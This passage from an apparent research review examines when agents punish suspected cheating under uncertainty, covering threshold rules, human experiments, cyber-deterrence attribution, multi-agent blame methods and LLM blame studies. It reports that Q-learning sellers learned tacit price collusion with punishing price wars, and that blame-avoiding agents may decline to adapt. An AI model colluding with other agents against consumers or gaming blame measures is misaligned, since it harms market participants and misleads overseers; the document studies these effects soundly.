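Her decision also depends on how much harm she would suffer from punishing an innocent supplier. If it did no harm, the threshold would fall to 0.25 and she would punish at all three accident rates. If she lost 10, it would rise to 0.79 and she would never punish. Her prior suspicion matters just as much. A buyer who thinks the supplier cheats 40% of the time puts the probability of guilt at 0.69 even in the volatile market, so she retaliates for a loss that a more trusting buyer would overlook.

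Waiting can help if the supplier is either always honest or always dishonest. A second loss in a row in the volatile market raises the probability of guilt from 0.45 to 0.74, because an honest supplier has two accidents in a row only 9% of the time. Waiting is less useful if the supplier makes a separate choice each time, since the earlier loss is then no evidence about the later one.

### Why neither leniency nor strictness is safe

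The calculation treats the supplier's rate of cheating as fixed, but a supplier that understands the buyer's rule can exploit it. If the buyer never punishes in the volatile market, the supplier can cheat more often and blame poor sales. Frequent accidents make cheating harder to detect there, so punishing becomes worthwhile for the buyer only once the supplier cheats more than 23% of the time, compared with 9% in the steady market.

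Suppose she instead punishes every loss. Accidents now weaken the deterrent, because an honest supplier is sometimes punished too. If a punishment reduces the supplier's payoff by 3 and accidents happen 30% of the time, a supplier that cheats raises its chance of punishment from 0.3 to 1 and its expected penalty by 2.1. That is barely enough to deter a supplier that gains 2 by cheating, and the punishment no longer deters it once the accident rate exceeds one third.

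If the threat of strict punishment stops all cheating, every remaining loss is an accident, and a buyer who knows this knows that any supplier she punishes is innocent. Under the threshold rule, she should then stop punishing, but cheating would become profitable again. To keep the deterrent, she has to punish losses regardless of what she believes caused them.

A player who retaliates for an accidental loss risks starting a feud. Suppose two players both use tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If one player defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, the first defects in the round after that, and they keep alternating until another mistake occurs. Each now averages 1.5 a round instead of 2. A player who defects only after two defections in a row would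 have ignored the mistake. But a partner who noticed this could defect every other round without retaliation, averaging 2.5 and leaving the lenient player with 1.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the game sometimes changed a player's chosen move. Where the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection. Many of them also tried to return to cooperation after punishing. This suggests that avoiding feuds was worth more to those players than stopping every deliberate defection that could pass for an error. However, the players used many different strategies, and leniency would do worse in a group with more people ready to exploit it. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment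 in 2016, and FORRT's atlas of replications counts the replication as successful because it found a significant effect in the same direction.

### How people judge an unlucky outcome

In a repeated game, a person may overlook a loss because it was probably an accident or because a feud would bring further losses. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, removed the second reason by having people meet only once. They also showed the responder what the other player had been trying to do.

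Player 1 divided $10 by rolling one of three dice. With the selfish die, a roll of 1 to 4 gave her all the money, a 5 split it equally, and a 6 gave it all to Player 2. The fair die usually produced an equal split, and the generous die usually gave everything to Player 2. The choice of die therefore revealed Player 1's intention, but any die could produce any result. Player 2 could then raise or lower Player 1's earnings by up to $9, at no cost to himself. He stated in advance what he would do for each of the nine combinations of die and result. The experimenters carried out his decision in only one game in ten, so that Player 1 had little reason to choose the fair die out of fear of punishment.

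The result mattered more than the choice of die. Across 30 responders, a selfish result lowered the average response by $4.29 compared with an equal split, and choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one. Eleven responders considered only the result, fourteen considered both the result and the intention, and none considered only the intention. The remaining five added $9 in every case.

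Some of this was dislike of an unequal division. In a second group, Player 1 had to roll a die that made all three results equally likely, so she had no influence over the division. A selfish result still lowered the response, but only by $2.17. Cushman and colleagues attribute the further $2.12 drop in the main game to control, meaning that people hold someone responsible for a bad result she could have made less likely, even if she was trying to be fair. In a third group, where Player 1 chose the division directly, a selfish choice lowered the response by $5.77, almost exactly the sum of the effects of intention, inequality and control.

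The effect of control is closer to blame for behaviour than to blame for intentions, and it resembles the strict policy of responding to the loss itself. Cushman and colleagues suggest that this policy makes sense between people who meet repeatedly, because it teaches the other person to take more care and prevents her from passing off a deliberate harm as an accident. Neither reason applied in their one-shot game, so they think the participants brought the habit from ordinary life. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

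It is also unclear how far the result extends to costly punishment. In the buyer's example, making punishment free lowers the threshold from one half to one third, so free punishment should make people more willing to punish someone who is probably innocent. People who had to pay to punish might consider the choice of die more carefully.

#### Suspicion about motives

In *Social Reward, Punishment, and Prosociality in Paranoia* (Raihani, Martinez-Gatell and colleagues, 2020), one player had 55 cents and could give some of it to a receiver who had 5 cents. The receiver could punish the giver by spending those 5 cents to take 15 cents away, and decided whether to do so for every possible gift. The giver always chose the amount deliberately, but the motive was unclear, because a person who gives nothing may be greedy or may want the other player to suffer.

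Of the 1,136 receivers, 65% would not punish any gift. Belief that the giver intended harm was the best predictor of who would. This belief alone accounted for about 62% of the variation the statistical model explained in the largest gift a receiver would punish. More paranoid participants saw more harmful intent, but their general paranoia alone accounted for only about 6%. Suspicion can also lead people to punish when they have not lost out. About 11% of receivers would punish a gift of 25 cents or more, which left them at least as well off as the giver.

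These results fit the buyer's example, where a higher prior probability of cheating makes the same loss worth punishing. However, Raihani and colleagues measured suspicion without varying it, so receivers who wanted to punish for some other reason might have judged the giver more harshly as a result.

### People who prefer not to know

A buyer who could inspect the supplier's accounts for free would punish only if she found cheating. This would raise her expected payoff from 0 to 1.36 in the volatile market and from 1.29 to 2.14 in the steady market. Free information can't make her worse off if she cares only about the payoffs in the calculation.

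Many people choose not to learn whether an offer is unfair. In *Deliberately ignoring inequality to avoid rejecting unfair offers* (Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues, 2024), 1,370 people in the United States responded to a low offer in an ultimatum game. They were offered either 10 or 30 cents from a sum of $1. Half knew the sum. The rest knew only that it was either $1 or twice the offer, which would have made the split equal, so they couldn't tell whether the proposer had been unfair at all. They could find out the sum for free before accepting or rejecting the offer.

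| What the responder knew | Share of offers rejected |
|---|---|
| Told the sum from the start | 18.6% |
| Could find out (everyone) | 21.3% |
| Chose to find out | 38.7% |
| Chose not to find out | 5.7% |

About 53% chose not to find out. They rejected few offers, and 128 of the 149 rejections in the uncertain group came from people who had looked. Even so, the option to remain ignorant did not significantly reduce punishment overall (18.6% versus 21.3%). Offer and colleagues conclude that the people willing to punish were the ones who chose to look.

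Refusing to look is consistent with the threshold rule if a person's threshold is so high that nothing she could learn would make her punish. The information would be of no use to her and might spoil her mood. Offer and colleagues had also expected some people to avoid finding out because they would feel compelled to reject an offer they knew was unfair. If there had been many such people, doubt would have lowered the overall rejection rate.

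The share who refuse to look depends heavily on the procedure. In a pilot study, it was 25% with one set of instructions. It rose to 64% when participants also learned that a computer had set the sum at random and that nobody would know whether they had looked, and when the option to continue without looking was preselected. Charging 10 cents for the information raised it to 95%, since so little money was at stake that even a small fee deterred people.

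Doubt does reduce punishment when people cannot resolve it. Offer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which responders accepted significantly lower offers when they could not find out how much money was being divided. A proposer who can hide the size of the sum therefore has more to gain than one who only hopes the responder won't check.

### Sellers that see only the market price

A Bayesian planner could apply the threshold rule directly, but a value learner does not estimate guilt. If its table has one entry for punishing after a loss, that entry averages over cases where the partner was guilty and cases where it was innocent. With enough experience against an unchanging partner, a value learner in the buyer's place would rate punishing 1.29 above not punishing in the steady market and 0.27 below it in the volatile one. It would therefore make the same choices as the planner, punishing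 in the steady market but not in the volatile one.

The difficulty is that partners change when they learn too. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, studied this with pairs of Q-learners competing in a market, so their results concern tacit agreement between sellers and not bargaining over offers. Each seller chooses how much to produce, and the price is

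price = d − q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub>

where q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> are the two outputs. Demand, d, is 290 or 310 with equal probability in each round. The sellers never see d or each other's output. They see only the last price.

Suppose both sellers have been producing 80. The price is 150 when demand is strong and 130 when it is weak. If one of them secretly raises its output to 100 while demand is strong, the price is also 130, so the other cannot tell whether its rival cheated or demand was weak. A price below 125 does reveal cheating. With one seller at 80 and the other at its maximum of 105, strong demand would still keep the price at 125, so a lower price must mean that demand was weak. The seller can then work out its rival's output by subtraction.

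If each seller maximises its profit given the other's output, each produces 100 and earns 10,000 on average. If they act together as a monopoly, each produces 75 and earns 11,250. After training, the sellers' profits were 76% of the way from 10,000 to 11,250.

#### Price wars after bad luck

When Calzolari and colleagues forced one trained seller to raise its output, the other raised its own, and both gradually returned to their earlier levels. The sellers reacted the same way to a spell of weak demand, which neither had caused. Green and Porter had predicted such price wars in a 1984 model of fully rational firms. If firms ignored low prices whenever weak demand might explain them, a firm could secretly expand its output and blame the market. To prevent this, firms have to punish some price drops that weak demand caused, but the punishment has to end, or the first fall in demand would start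 a permanent price war.

The trained sellers could not count the rounds of a price war because they remembered only the last price. If a seller produced a fixed larger amount whenever the price was below some level, its extra output would keep the price low and the war would never end. On average, the sellers avoided this by raising output after the price fell, but not by enough to keep the price that low. The next price was therefore a little higher, so they responded a little less strongly, and the war gradually ended.

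Sellers responded more harshly to a forced increase in output when demand was weak. Calzolari and colleagues point out that the price then falls too far for chance to explain, so there is no risk of confusing cheating with chance. But a seller that reacts only to the last price would respond this way even if it could not tell the two apart. The same increase in output leads to a lower price when demand is weak, and these sellers respond more strongly to lower prices.

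The price wars are also not costly punishment in the sense used here, because raising output after a low price increases a seller's immediate profit. If its rival produces 80, a seller earns 11,200 on average by producing 80 and 11,700 by producing 90. But by producing more, the seller risks the future income from restraint, which corresponds to the harm k in the buyer's example.

#### What the doubt costs

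To measure the effect of doubt, Calzolari and colleagues also trained sellers that could see each other's past outputs, and repeated both versions with constant demand. The table gives profits as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. In the last column, demand takes five values from 250 to 350.

| What the sellers see | Constant demand | Demand varies by 20 | Demand varies by 100 |
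|---|---|---|---|
| Past outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Last price only | 89.6% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

With constant demand, sellers that saw only the price did better than those that could also see outputs, probably because they had a smaller table to learn. Small swings in demand lowered the price-only sellers' joint gains by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the others. The difference of about 9 points is the loss from not knowing what caused a low price. With larger swings, that loss was nearly 18 points, still far from enough to eliminate the sellers' joint gains.

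The sellers also became more lenient in the noisier market. Their average response was almost flat at fairly high prices, and only a large fall led them to raise output. This is consistent with the threshold rule, because a moderate loss is weaker evidence that the partner caused it when accidents are larger. However, the averages come from 1,000 pairs whose strategies varied considerably, so a gradual average response could conceal many abrupt ones. What a seller learns to do after a low price also depends on its partner. When Calzolari and colleagues put trained sellers into new pairs, profits fell from about 75% to 40% of the possible gain before the sellers adapted to each other.

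### Sellers that can see demand

If hidden demand causes mistaken price wars, sellers that can see demand should avoid them. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) trained pairs of Q-learners that saw whether demand was weak or strong before choosing a price. They sold identical products, so customers bought from the cheaper seller. But they could also see each other's previous prices, so the results are not cleanly comparable with those for sellers that saw only a market price. A seller that can see its rival's price does not need to know demand to work out what the rival charged.

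With a discount factor of 0.96, about half of the pairs settled on a single price that both sellers charged whether demand was weak or strong. They earned 81% of the highest joint profit. Undercutting started price wars in these pairs, but weak demand did not. In deviation tests, cutting the price by the smallest possible amount was unprofitable for the seller 83% of the time when demand was weak and 69% of the time when it was strong. A cut was profitable more often in strong demand because there were more customers to win. After a cut, both sellers charged low prices for several rounds and then returned abruptly to the old price, whereas the sellers that saw only the market price returned gradually.

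Ye also trained sellers that could see each other's prices but not demand, which is a better test of what observing demand adds. The table shows average profits per round in the most common pricing pattern.

| Who sees demand | Discount factor 0.96 | Discount factor 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 6.92 | 3.38 |
| Neither seller | 7.02 | 3.63 |
| Only one seller | 6.63 | 1.92 |

Seeing demand did not raise profits. This makes sense because sellers that can see each other's prices already know whether a rival has undercut them. A seller that sees demand also knows when undercutting would be most tempting. Seeing what its partner did seems to help an agent avoid mistaken retaliation more than seeing its own luck does.

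However, an agent can see its partner's action and still misjudge the reason for it. This may explain the low profit of 1.92 when only one of the less patient sellers saw demand. When both saw it, about half of the pairs learned to charge around 2.1 in weak demand and 1.1 in strong demand, which left little to gain by undercutting when the temptation was greatest. A seller that cannot see demand would see only that its rival's price had suddenly dropped. According to Ye, it treats the drop as an attack and retaliates, until the informed seller gives up and charges the same low price in all conditions. Agents in the coin game made a similar mistake when they punished a partner for following a standard of fairness they did not share.

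Retaliation may not have caused the low profits. A seller that cannot see demand cannot match a price that depends on it, so the pattern might have broken down even without punishment. Pairs in which both sellers saw demand did not rely on punishment to keep the pattern going, since forced undercuts were profitable in about 55% of cases.

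## Several suspects: when it is unclear which agent caused the loss

The buyer in the previous section had only one supplier to suspect. If she deals with several, she may know for certain that one of them cheated and still have no good reason to punish any of them.

With the same payoffs as before (a cost of 1, a benefit of 4 if the supplier is guilty and a harm of 2 if it is innocent), she should punish a supplier only if its probability of guilt is above 0.5. Suppose that exactly one supplier has kept money from a joint sale, and she has no reason to suspect one more than another.

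| Suspects | Chance that each is guilty | Expected gain from punishing one | Gain from punishing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | −1.5 | −6 |

If she punishes all three suspects, she is sure to punish the cheat, which is worth 4 to her. But punishing them reduces her payoff by 3, and harm from the two innocent suppliers reduces it by another 4, so she ends up 3 worse off than if she had let the loss pass. Any supplier that can work this out may cheat safely as long as it leaves no evidence.

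The supplier in the previous section gained 2 by cheating and lost 3 when the buyer punished it. If she punished one of three suspects at random, a supplier that cheated would expect to lose only 1 and would still come out ahead. She could threaten to punish all three, which would restore the full penalty of 3, but she would have no reason to carry out the threat. The threat would also fail to deter a supplier that expected another to cheat, because it would lose 3 whatever it did.

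### How one suspect gives cover to another

Usually the buyer has some evidence. Suppose she has two suppliers, A and B, and in each round one of them, chosen at random, can cheat. After a loss, a clue points to the guilty supplier with probability 0.7 and to the innocent one with probability 0.3. The table shows what happens if A begins to cheat more often while B behaves as before.

| | A and B each cheat 20% of the time | A cheats 60%, B cheats 20% |
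|---|---|---|
| Clue points to A: probability that A is guilty | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Expected gain from punishing A | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| Clue points to B: probability that B is guilty | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Expected gain from punishing B | 1.20 | −0.38 |

Because of A's bad record, A is now the more likely culprit even when the clue points to B, with a probability of 0.56, and the buyer does slightly better to punish A. B could raise its cheating rate to about 26% before a clue against it would again justify punishing it. A value learner in the buyer's place would also eventually stop punishing B after such a clue, as its estimate of the value of doing so fell from 1.20 towards −0.38.

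*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) analyses this kind of cover in a model of cyberattacks. At most one of several attackers gets a chance to strike. The defender then sees a signal, which may point to the right attacker or the wrong one, or suggest that nothing happened, and decides whom to retaliate against. Retaliating against a guilty attacker is worth y to her, and against an innocent one y − 1, which is negative. She therefore retaliates when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. Dividing the buyer's payoffs by 6 gives y = 0.5 and the same threshold as before.

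Retaliation costs an attacker 1. Attacker i strikes if the benefit x<sub>i</sub> of an attack exceeds the amount by which attacking raises his chance of suffering retaliation:

x<sub>i</sub> > Σ<sub>s</sub> (π<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup> − π<sub>0</sub><sup>s</sup>) r<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup>

Here π<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup> is the probability of signal s after an attack by i, π<sub>0</sub><sup>s</sup> is its probability when nobody attacked, and r<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup> is the probability that the defender retaliates against i after seeing s. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects him more and the others less after every signal of an attack. She becomes less likely to retaliate against the others, so they attack for smaller benefits than before.

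This boldness does not have to spread until everyone attacks. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium, because suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes compared with the others. If they all doubled their attack rates, each would be at least as suspect as before, so retaliation would not fall. Models of crime waves, by contrast, often have several equilibria, because more crime leaves the police with less time for each case.

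If the signals treat all attackers alike, those who are aggressive by nature still attack most often, but they wait for larger benefits because they face more retaliation. The milder ones attack for benefits that would not tempt them if they were the only suspects. A defender therefore can't safely focus on the most aggressive attacker, because if she blamed him for every attack, the others could attack freely. Baliga and colleagues see the same incentive to hide behind other suspects in Russia's hack of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence routed the hack through North Korean internet addresses, and North Korea was already a prime suspect for such attacks.

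### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In this model, a defender may see an attack where there was none, miss a real attack, or suspect the wrong agent. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because each remaining alarm is better evidence of guilt. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender correctly identifies the newly detected attackers, or if the extra detection doesn't change how well she identifies attackers.

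Detection can do harm when it adds confusion about who attacked. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Each attacker has an opportunity to attack a third of the time, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, an Israeli attack produces an Israeli-looking signal with probability 2/3 and otherwise goes unnoticed. A Saudi attack looks Israeli, looks Saudi or goes unnoticed, each with probability 1/3. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran is therefore 76% sure of Israel's guilt after an Israeli-looking signal and certain of Saudi guilt after a Saudi-looking one, so it retaliates after both.

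Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. Deterrence collapses in the following steps.

1. At the old attack rates, a Saudi-looking signal now means a Saudi attack only 38% of the time and an Israeli one 62% of the time. Iran is not sure enough of either, so it stops retaliating after this signal.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer faces any retaliation, so it attacks at every opportunity.
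3. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli. Iran's confidence after an Israeli-looking signal drops from 76% to 62%, so it stops retaliating after that signal too.
4. Israel now also attacks at every opportunity.

The overall chance of an attack rises from 43% to 67%, even though Iran detects more attacks. For the same reason, the defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it without being able to identify the attacker. Detecting such an attack makes her less sure about everyone else without leading her to punish the attacker.

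More precise identification can also backfire, even with a single suspect. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 3/4 after an attack and 1/4 when there was none. The attacker gains 1/3 by attacking, and the defender must be at least 50% sure there was an attack before she retaliates. In equilibrium he attacks 25% of the time, so she is exactly 50% sure after an alarm.

Suppose a third of the alarms caused by real attacks also contain a snippet of code that proves who was responsible. An alarm without the snippet is then weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might have contained it. The attacker can therefore attack more often before such alarms justify retaliation, and in this example the attack rate is 33%. The defender always retaliates when she finds the snippet, but she retaliates after only a third of the other alarms. Before, she retaliated after two thirds of all alarms.

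These reversals depend on the attacker knowing how good the defender's evidence is, and on the defender choosing her best response after each signal. Baliga and colleagues find that she can deter more attacks by committing to a policy in advance. Under the best policy, she may retaliate less after very ambiguous attacks, and she gets tougher on the attackers who are easiest to deter, even if they aren't the most aggressive.

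In bargaining between competitors, a supplier may win business when the buyer drops its rival, which would give it a reason to frame the rival as well as to avoid blame itself. The model omits this motive because it assumes that an attacker gains nothing when the defender retaliates against somebody else. It also takes the defender's benefit from retaliation as given, so it can be used to work out when a defender should act on a suspicion, but not how a learning agent would come to value doing so.

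### Groups that vote on whether to retaliate

If several agents suffer the loss together, they may need to agree on a response. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition of states that must vote before it retaliates against a known adversary. Members sometimes vote to retaliate even though an accident or another actor caused the incident. Their voting probabilities are fixed, so no agent in the model learns.

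In one of his cases, each of four members votes to retaliate with probability 0.6 after a real attack and 0.2 after a false alarm. The number of votes required then determines how often each kind of error occurs. The last two columns give the share of retaliation that would hit a guilty adversary if the adversary caused half of all incidents or one in ten.

| Votes required | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates after a false alarm | Justified, if guilty in half of incidents | Justified, if guilty in one in ten |
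|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 59% | 62% | 15% |
| 2 | 82% | 18% | 82% | 34% |
| 3 | 48% | 3% | 95% | 66% |
| 4 | 13% | 0.2% | 99% | 90% |

Aambø chooses the rule with the largest gap between the first two percentages, which here requires two votes. Two votes also worked best on average across the 14 sets of probabilities he tried. He calls this majority rule, although two out of four is only half. Across all sets but one, in which the votes were almost random, the coalition retaliated after 92% of real attacks and 12% of false alarms. An adversary facing a 92% chance of retaliation would attack only if it stood to gain more than 11.5 times what it would lose from retaliation. Equal votes distinguished attacks from false alarms better on average than any of the six unequal schemes, and giving one member all the power did worst.

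However, the gap between the two percentages does not reflect the prior probability that the adversary is guilty. If it is responsible for only one incident in ten, about two thirds of the punishments under a two-vote rule fall on an innocent party. A group with the buyer's payoffs should then require three votes. Groups with many possible culprits are often in this position, because each one's prior probability of guilt is low.

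The calculation also assumes that members judge independently and vote honestly. If all four relied on the same intelligence report and voted the same way, the coalition would retaliate after 60% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms under every rule in the table, so voting would add no protection. Members might also vote strategically if carrying out retaliation would burden some of them more than others.

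### Dividing blame among agents that act together

So far, one agent has caused the whole loss. When agents act together, several may have contributed to it, and even a perfect record of what they did may not settle how much blame each deserves. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied how to calculate it for agents that share a single payoff. They define the group's inefficiency as

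Δ = J(π*) − J(π<sup>b</sup>)

where J is the expected total payoff, discounted over time, π* is the best joint policy and π<sup>b</sup> is the policy the agents actually followed. For any subgroup S, Δ<sub>S</sub> is the improvement its members could have made by changing their behaviour in the best way while everyone else carried on as before.

Suppose a maker and a shipper fill an order together. They earned 4 and could have earned 10, so Δ is 6. If the maker alone had done its best, they would have earned 6, a gain of 2. If the shipper alone had done its best, they would have earned 7, a gain of 3. The remaining 1 required both to improve.

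The simplest method, marginal contribution, blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. That gives 2 and 3, and leaves 1 unassigned. The Shapley value, a standard formula for sharing costs, averages over the orders in which the agents could have improved. For the maker, this is

½ × 2 + ½ × (6 − 3) = 2.5

The first term is what the maker adds if it improves first, and the second is what it adds after the shipper has already improved. The shipper's share is ½ × 3 + ½ × (6 − 2) = 3.5, so the two shares add up to the whole loss.

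Marginal contribution works poorly in extreme cases. If either agent alone could have prevented the entire loss, it assigns 6 to each, a total of 12 for a loss of 6. If neither could have reduced the loss alone but both together could have prevented it, it assigns nothing to either. The Shapley value assigns 3 to each in both cases.

But the Shapley value can also assign an agent more blame after it improves. Suppose the maker adapts to the shipper's bad schedule. This raises their earnings from 4 to 5, but the maker's new method suits only that schedule, so they would still earn 5 if the shipper did its best. The maker's blame rises to ½ × (6 − 5) + ½ × (10 − 5) = 3, while the shipper's falls from 3.5 to 2 although it has changed nothing. An agent that wants to avoid blame would prefer not to adapt. Triantafyllou and colleagues found this problem in a simulation in which one agent could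 override another's mistakes. Under the Shapley value, the overriding agent's blame was not lowest when it planned with a correct model of its partner.

They prove that no method can avoid this problem while also distributing the whole loss, treating equal contributors equally and assigning no blame to agents that made no difference. Their own method, average participation, does not distribute the whole loss. For each possible group that includes the agent, it divides the group's avoidable loss equally among the members whose behaviour matters, then averages the agent's shares over all groups. In the original example, the maker gets (2 + 6/2)/3 = 1.67 and the shipper gets (3 + 6/2)/3 = 2. After the maker adapts, its blame falls to (1 + 5/2)/3 = 1.17, as it should.

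#### When nobody knows exactly what the agents did

All these figures assume that the investigator knows the agents' policies. Suppose the evidence fits a second account just as well, in which better work by the maker alone would have raised earnings only to 5, and better shipping alone to 9. The Shapley value then assigns 1 to the maker and 5 to the shipper.

One method is to calculate blame from the most likely account of what happened. In simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues, this typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Their safer rule gives each agent the lowest blame it would receive under any plausible account. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

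In the example, the maker is blamed for 1 of the loss and the shipper for 3.5. Nobody is blamed for the remaining 1.5, even though the two agents certainly caused it between them. Protecting each agent from unfair blame therefore lets both escape some of the blame, much as the buyer's threshold protects all three equally likely suspects. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assigning too little blame may do harm if agents then go unpunished for bad behaviour.

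A negotiating agent would find these methods hard to use because it would need to know the best joint policy, and the number of groups to consider grows from 3 for two agents to 1,023 for ten. The agents in this framework also share one payoff, while bargainers want different outcomes and may disagree about which joint policy is best. The resulting score measures how much of a loss an agent could have prevented, as blame for behaviour does in the frustration model, and does not account for intentions. An agent could not use this score as p in the threshold rule, because a high score does not mean that cheating is likely.

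### How language models share blame with a partner

Language models can assign blame without calculating anything. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested how they do this for losses they helped to cause, using a foraging task rather than bargaining. Two agents each chose one of nine numbered locations, where higher numbers meant more food but a greater risk of being caught by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of the two choices and shared the reward or loss equally. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The researchers ran 400 pairs of agents on Llama 3.3 (70B), gave each agent a cautious, neutral or risk-seeking personality, and compared the agents with 764 people.

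Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.081 for people and 0.031 for agents, so the agents were less self-serving. People who had chosen a riskier location than their partner accepted more of the blame after a capture. Agents did too, but the relationship was only about half as strong (a slope of 0.036, compared with 0.066 for people). The difference in risk affected people's judgments more after failures than after successes, while the opposite was true for agents.

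The more important result for retaliation is that the agents' judgments had little connection with what they did. People who gave more weight to their partner's payoff were also less self-serving when they assigned responsibility. This link was weaker in the agents and disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. People also responded when their partner moved towards them, but the agents showed no detectable response. A model that blames its partner might therefore treat it no differently in the next round. Okada and colleagues could not test this directly because the task had no option to punish, and they studied only one model.

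Language models also assign blame among other parties. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, gave 32 models 7,639 questions about stories that ended badly. In one, a general orders a strike on an abandoned building, unaware that there are workers inside. A platoon leader and a soldier both know about the workers, but the platoon leader chooses that building anyway and the strike goes ahead. The models had to say how responsible and how blameworthy each of the three was. Their answers only partly matched human judgments, though larger models came closer.

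Yu and colleagues also searched the models' internal activity for five considerations: whether a person acted intentionally, acted freely, could foresee the harm, could prevent it and had a duty to do so. They detected some of these, and altering the corresponding activity changed the models' judgments in the direction psychological theory predicts. This suggests that the models do more than react to a bad outcome. But the stories state who did what, and the researchers kept only questions on which two experts gave the same answer. The test therefore provides little evidence about cases in which the culprit is unknown or reasonable people disagree, which are the hard cases for an agent deciding whether to retaliate.

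### Named and anonymous learners

Experiments that hide agents' identities come closer to controlling whether agents can tell who caused a loss. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compares identifiable and anonymous players in a game called Clean Up. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a later account of this work. Five players collect apples from an orchard, but the apples stop growing if a nearby river becomes too polluted. Cleaning the river helps everyone but takes time away from collecting apples, so each player is tempted to leave it to the others.

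In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike and their recent cleaning was not shown. Both people and deep reinforcement learning agents cleaned significantly more, and collected more apples as a group, in the identifiable condition. They also took turns at cleaning more often.

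The agents did not learn to care about their reputation from apples alone, because the researchers added a penalty to their reward:

−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the amount the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β between 0.16 and 0.20. At the middle of these ranges, an agent that cleans 2 units less than average loses 5.4, and one that cleans 2 units more loses 0.36. The agents therefore had a strong reason to keep up with the group.

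This design explains part of the effect of anonymity. The penalty depends on what the others have contributed, and the anonymous condition corrupted that information, so it disrupted the motive the researchers had added. The result is more informative for people, because nobody gave them such a motive. But the experiment changed both the colours and the contribution records, so it can't separate the effect of knowing who is who from the effect of knowing how much each player has contributed.

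It also measured contributions, not retaliation. People may have cleaned more because they feared bad treatment from others, wanted to look generous, or found it easier to take turns with players they recognised. Hughes and colleagues point out that some other learning agents cooperate in Clean Up by matching how much the rest of the group cleans, and that anonymity should not affect these agents. Such an agent can withdraw its help from a group that cleans too little, but it can't single out the player responsible.

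None of the studies cited here tests whether retaliation by bargaining learners depends on how well they can tell which of several agents caused a loss. The Diplomacy experiments had seven players, but everyone could see who had broken a contract. In the markets where sellers saw only the price, each seller had just one rival, so the only question was whether that rival or weak demand had caused the loss.

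A researcher could test this directly by training one buyer with three suppliers and varying the accuracy of her clues about which one cheated. If the suppliers cheat equally often and the wrong clues fall evenly on the two innocent ones, a buyer with the payoffs used here should learn to punish only when the clues are right more than half the time. The researcher could then replace one supplier with a program that always cheats. The other two would be using the program as cover if they learned to cheat more when the clues were poor but not when the clues were perfect.
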